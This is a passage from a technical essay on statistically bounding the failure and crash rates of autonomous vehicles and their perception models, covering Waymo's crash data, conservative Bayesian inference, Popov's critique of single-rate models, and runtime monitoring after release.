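Commercial fleets have since made part of that pessimism outdated. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five US urban areas. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of fault. Waymo puts the reduction in serious or fatal crashes at 47, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. By September, Waymo (2026) had reached 270 million miles.

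Three crashes in 220 million miles give a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of one per 28 million miles, assuming crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate. That bound is still 84% below the human benchmark, if the benchmark is right. The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo's comparison combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, so it gives no separate bound on deaths.

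The bound describes an average over these areas and over every software version the cars used. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The miles are also unevenly spread, with 80.6 million in Phoenix and 5.4 million in Atlanta. At the average benchmark rate for the five areas, human drivers would have about 1.2 serious crashes over the Atlanta distance and about a 30% chance of having none, so a record of no serious crashes there would be weak evidence of how safe the cars are in Atlanta. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

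### From crashes back to missed detections

A missed pedestrian rarely ends in a crash. The lidar or radar may detect the person, the camera may recover in the next frame, the planner may have left enough room, or the pedestrian may step back. Let M be the number of perception failures per mile, c the chance that one of them causes a serious crash, and O the rate of serious crashes from other causes. The crash rate is then

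C = cM + O.

A tight bound on the serious-crash rate, C, does not bound the perception model's failure rate, M, unless c, the fraction of failures that cause a serious crash, is known. If C is at most one per 28 million miles and one failure in 10,000 causes a serious crash, the perception model could fail as often as once every 2,800 miles. If only one failure in a million does, it could fail as often as once every 28 miles. The crash rate can also change when engineers replace the planner, even if the perception model stays the same.

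Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning could keep a vehicle's failure rate far below that of its learned parts, and roughly constant while those parts change. This would protect passengers, but a perception model could then get much worse before the crash record showed it.

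Measuring M requires labelled logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to obtain them for a safety monitor that either allows or blocks the planned manoeuvre. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later sensor data show whether that was right. If the monitor makes the car brake, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. An analyst then has to simulate what would have happened if the manoeuvre had gone ahead, so the label depends on the simulation.

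Later frames can label a detector's earlier results in the same way. If the car first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, the pedestrian was probably visible at 40 metres, so the log contains evidence of the earlier miss. These counts of misses will be too low, because a pedestrian whom no sensor ever detects leaves no such evidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their examples do not yet link a classifier's failure rate to the safety of the whole vehicle.

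### Conservative Bayesian inference

A tester who cannot wait for 275 million miles of driving may want to use what engineers already believe about the system. A full prior distribution requires many details that nobody can justify, and those details strongly affect the result when few or no failures have been observed. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few prior beliefs and uses the worst prior consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version.

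In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states three numbers:

- an engineering goal ε for the failure rate;
- the prior confidence θ that the system meets the goal;
- a floor below which the rate cannot lie, for example because a tyre can always burst.

The assessor then wants to know how confident to be, after n clean miles, that the failure rate is at most p, where p is above ε. The worst prior concentrates all its probability on two rates. It puts θ exactly at ε, the rate at which a system that meets the goal is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a system that breaks the claim is most likely to produce one. Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible confidence:

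θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For confidence level C*, this leads to

n ≈ ln[C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − C*)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and the goal to one hundredth of that rate. With a prior confidence θ of 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9) = 0.75, and dividing it by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. The next table gives results from the same formula for other prior confidences, and for a detector with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000.

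| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Failure-free detector tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 57,100 |
| 50% | 273 million | 32,700 |
| 90% | 69 million | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Counting alone, no prior | 275 million | 29,956 |

The saving comes entirely from the prior, and an assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the goal needs no test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulations, on verification of the safety subsystems and on how often similar systems proved as safe as intended. The last kind of evidence is scarce. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, n successes in n earlier projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one succeeds, so a 90% probability requires eight successes in eight projects. A success here would be a car with at most one death per 9 billion miles, and confirming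 that for just one earlier car by counting deaths would take 27.5 billion miles.

The method never supports a claim below the goal, however many miles accumulate without a failure. With θ = 0.9, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles requires 186 million miles if no death occurs, but 3.9 billion if one does. The requirement rises because the death changes the worst prior, which now places the 90% belief at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car met its goal.

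Knowing the type of failure can weaken the result further. In the monitor that Salako and Muhammad study, a failure is either a false alarm or a missed hazard. If the assessor has to allow that a good monitor might never give false alarms, one false alarm reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each type, confidence recovers, but in one case this took about a thousand times as many successes as an analysis that ignored the types required.

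They also consider what happens if successive results may not be independent. Confidence then rises at first as clean results accumulate, but later falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could also mean that the monitor has operated only in benign conditions.

When the car moves to a second city, the assessor also needs a belief about whether that city is no more dangerous than the first. Suppose the car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city, enough for the human-level claim there. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, Zhao and colleagues require 19 million more miles there. At 80% confidence, the requirement rises to 170 million, more than the first city needed, because the assessor's belief about the goal applied only to the first city.

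A Gaussian process needs a much more detailed prior than conservative Bayesian inference does. The prior specifies how strongly the margins at every pair of inputs vary together, and the credible bound follows from that one prior instead of the worst in a large set. Because the margins are linked, a pass in thin fog is also evidence about slightly thicker fog, whereas conservative Bayesian inference treats all miles alike.

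Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption behind that benefit. They write that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software", because software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than at high levels of some identifiable stress. Their objection applies less to image models than to flight-control logic, since detectors tend to get worse as distance or fog increases. But the centreline tracker's failure in its own afternoon shadow did come from such a combination.

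### One failure rate or several

Counting miles and conservative Bayesian inference both assign the same failure rate to every mile. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that a single rate cannot represent driving environments with different risks. A million easy motorway miles may provide very little evidence about the failure rate in a city centre in the rain.

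Popov illustrates this with an invented example of five driving conditions. Each has its own prior for the accident rate, and the prior for the worst condition has a mean of 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. A second prior describes how often each condition occurs, with the worst one expected on 10% of miles. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, with 127 of those miles in the worst condition. The table shows the probability that the overall accident rate is below a given limit.

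| Limit on accidents per 1,000 miles | Before the 500 miles | After, conservative Bayesian inference | After, one rate with a full prior | After, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 54% | 56% | 36% |
| 3 | 82% | 93% | 91% | 76% |

When each condition has its own accident rate, 500 miles without an accident raise the overall expected rate under Popov's priors from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. The accident-free miles lower the expected rate in every condition, and the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95 if the mix of conditions had stayed the same. But the expected share of the worst condition rises from 10% to 23%, which more than cancels the improvement.

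This result depends on treating the 500 miles as a sample of future driving. Popov's prior for the mix carries as much weight as 100 miles, so the new miles outweigh it five to one. If the company sent its cars into difficult conditions on purpose, the mix of test miles is not evidence about customers' journeys, and the new miles should change only the rates. The example is still useful because a model with a single rate cannot distinguish these cases.

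Popov concludes that conservative Bayesian inference is not always conservative. Salako and Muhammad reply that its guarantee holds only for a given statistical model and given data, and that the inference would have been conservative here if it had included the driving conditions. Both positions support recording the conditions along with the miles.

### Would a surrogate over conditions help?

Popov assumes that the rates in different conditions are independent, so a failure-free mile at dusk does not change the estimate for night. He points out that a single-rate model assumes the opposite, so every mile updates the estimates for all conditions equally. A Gaussian process lies between the two. A very short length scale makes the conditions nearly independent, and a very long one makes them share a single rate.

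Suppose a surrogate models the logarithm of the failure rate, with the same prior spread for day and night and a correlation of ρ between them. If testing over many daytime miles shows that the daytime rate is a tenth of what the tester expected, the median estimate for night falls by a factor of 10^ρ, even with no night testing. The night estimate doesn't change if ρ = 0, but it falls by a factor of 3.2 if ρ = 0.5 and 7.9 if ρ = 0.9.

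With such a surrogate, the tester can average predictions over any new mix of conditions, which addresses that part of Popov's criticism. How to choose ρ remains open. Popov suggests copulas, a general way to model dependence between random variables, but leaves the choice of their parameters to future work. The tester can estimate ρ from field data only if several conditions produce enough failures to compare, which takes a long time with a good detector.

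Place can also serve as a condition, because a car that drives the same streets repeatedly can record where its detector performs badly and predict its performance on the next visit. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learn from Experience*, using 60 kilometres of urban driving. One version based its predictions on earlier drives through the same place, and a second gave more weight to drives on which the place had looked similar. The predictions were used to decide where the car should offer to drive itself. Both versions led to fewer wrong decisions, and weighting by appearance made the predictions more accurate.

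This works because detectors fail often enough to reveal a pattern. Popov cites studies in which object detectors succeed only about 80% of the time, and at that level a few visits are enough to tell a bad junction from a good one. When failures are rare, a few visits without a failure cannot show that a junction's failure rate is low, so that claim has to rely on a kernel to pool data from similar places.

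### Monitoring after release

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, argue for continuous monitoring because the mix of conditions in service keeps changing and a test set represents only one mix. In their method, a separate detector flags images that look unlike the training data. They correct the share of flagged images for the detector's known error rates, then estimate the system's current accuracy by averaging its previously measured accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar images, weighted by the corrected shares.

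Suppose the shift detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and flags 9% of all images in service. The true share of unfamiliar images is then (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 4.7%. If the image model is right on 99% of familiar images and 80% of unfamiliar ones, its estimated accuracy in service is 98.1%.

The operator needs no new labels, so the estimate can follow daily changes in the mix of images. On five data sets with simulated deployment conditions, the estimate was typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to be useful for a medical image model with an accuracy of 90%, but far too coarse for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that the next unfamiliar images will be as difficult as the earlier ones, and this may not hold under a new kind of shift.

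Labelled failures can refute a claimed rate, but often only after considerable harm. If a company claims to match the human fatality rate and its true rate is ten times higher, 3.6 deaths are expected in 33 million miles. Two deaths are enough to reject the claim at the 5% level, and the chance of at least two is 87%. If the true rate is only twice the claimed one, having about the same chance of rejecting the claim requires roughly 830 million miles, with about 18 expected deaths. Publication adds further delay. Waymo, which ties its updates to the federal schedule for crash reports, published its results to the end of March on 24 June.

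Missed detections are more frequent than deaths, so they can refute a surrogate much earlier. The tester adds up the surrogate's predicted failure probabilities over all logged approaches and compares the sum with the number of failures. If the surrogate predicts 0.2 failures in 100,000 independent approaches, it implies about a 0.1% chance of three or more. Three missed runways would therefore be strong evidence that the kernel or another assumption is wrong, although they are too few to measure the failure rate precisely. Zero failures would be only weak evidence for the surrogate, because 100,000 approaches would still have a 37% chance of producing none if the true rate were five times the prediction.
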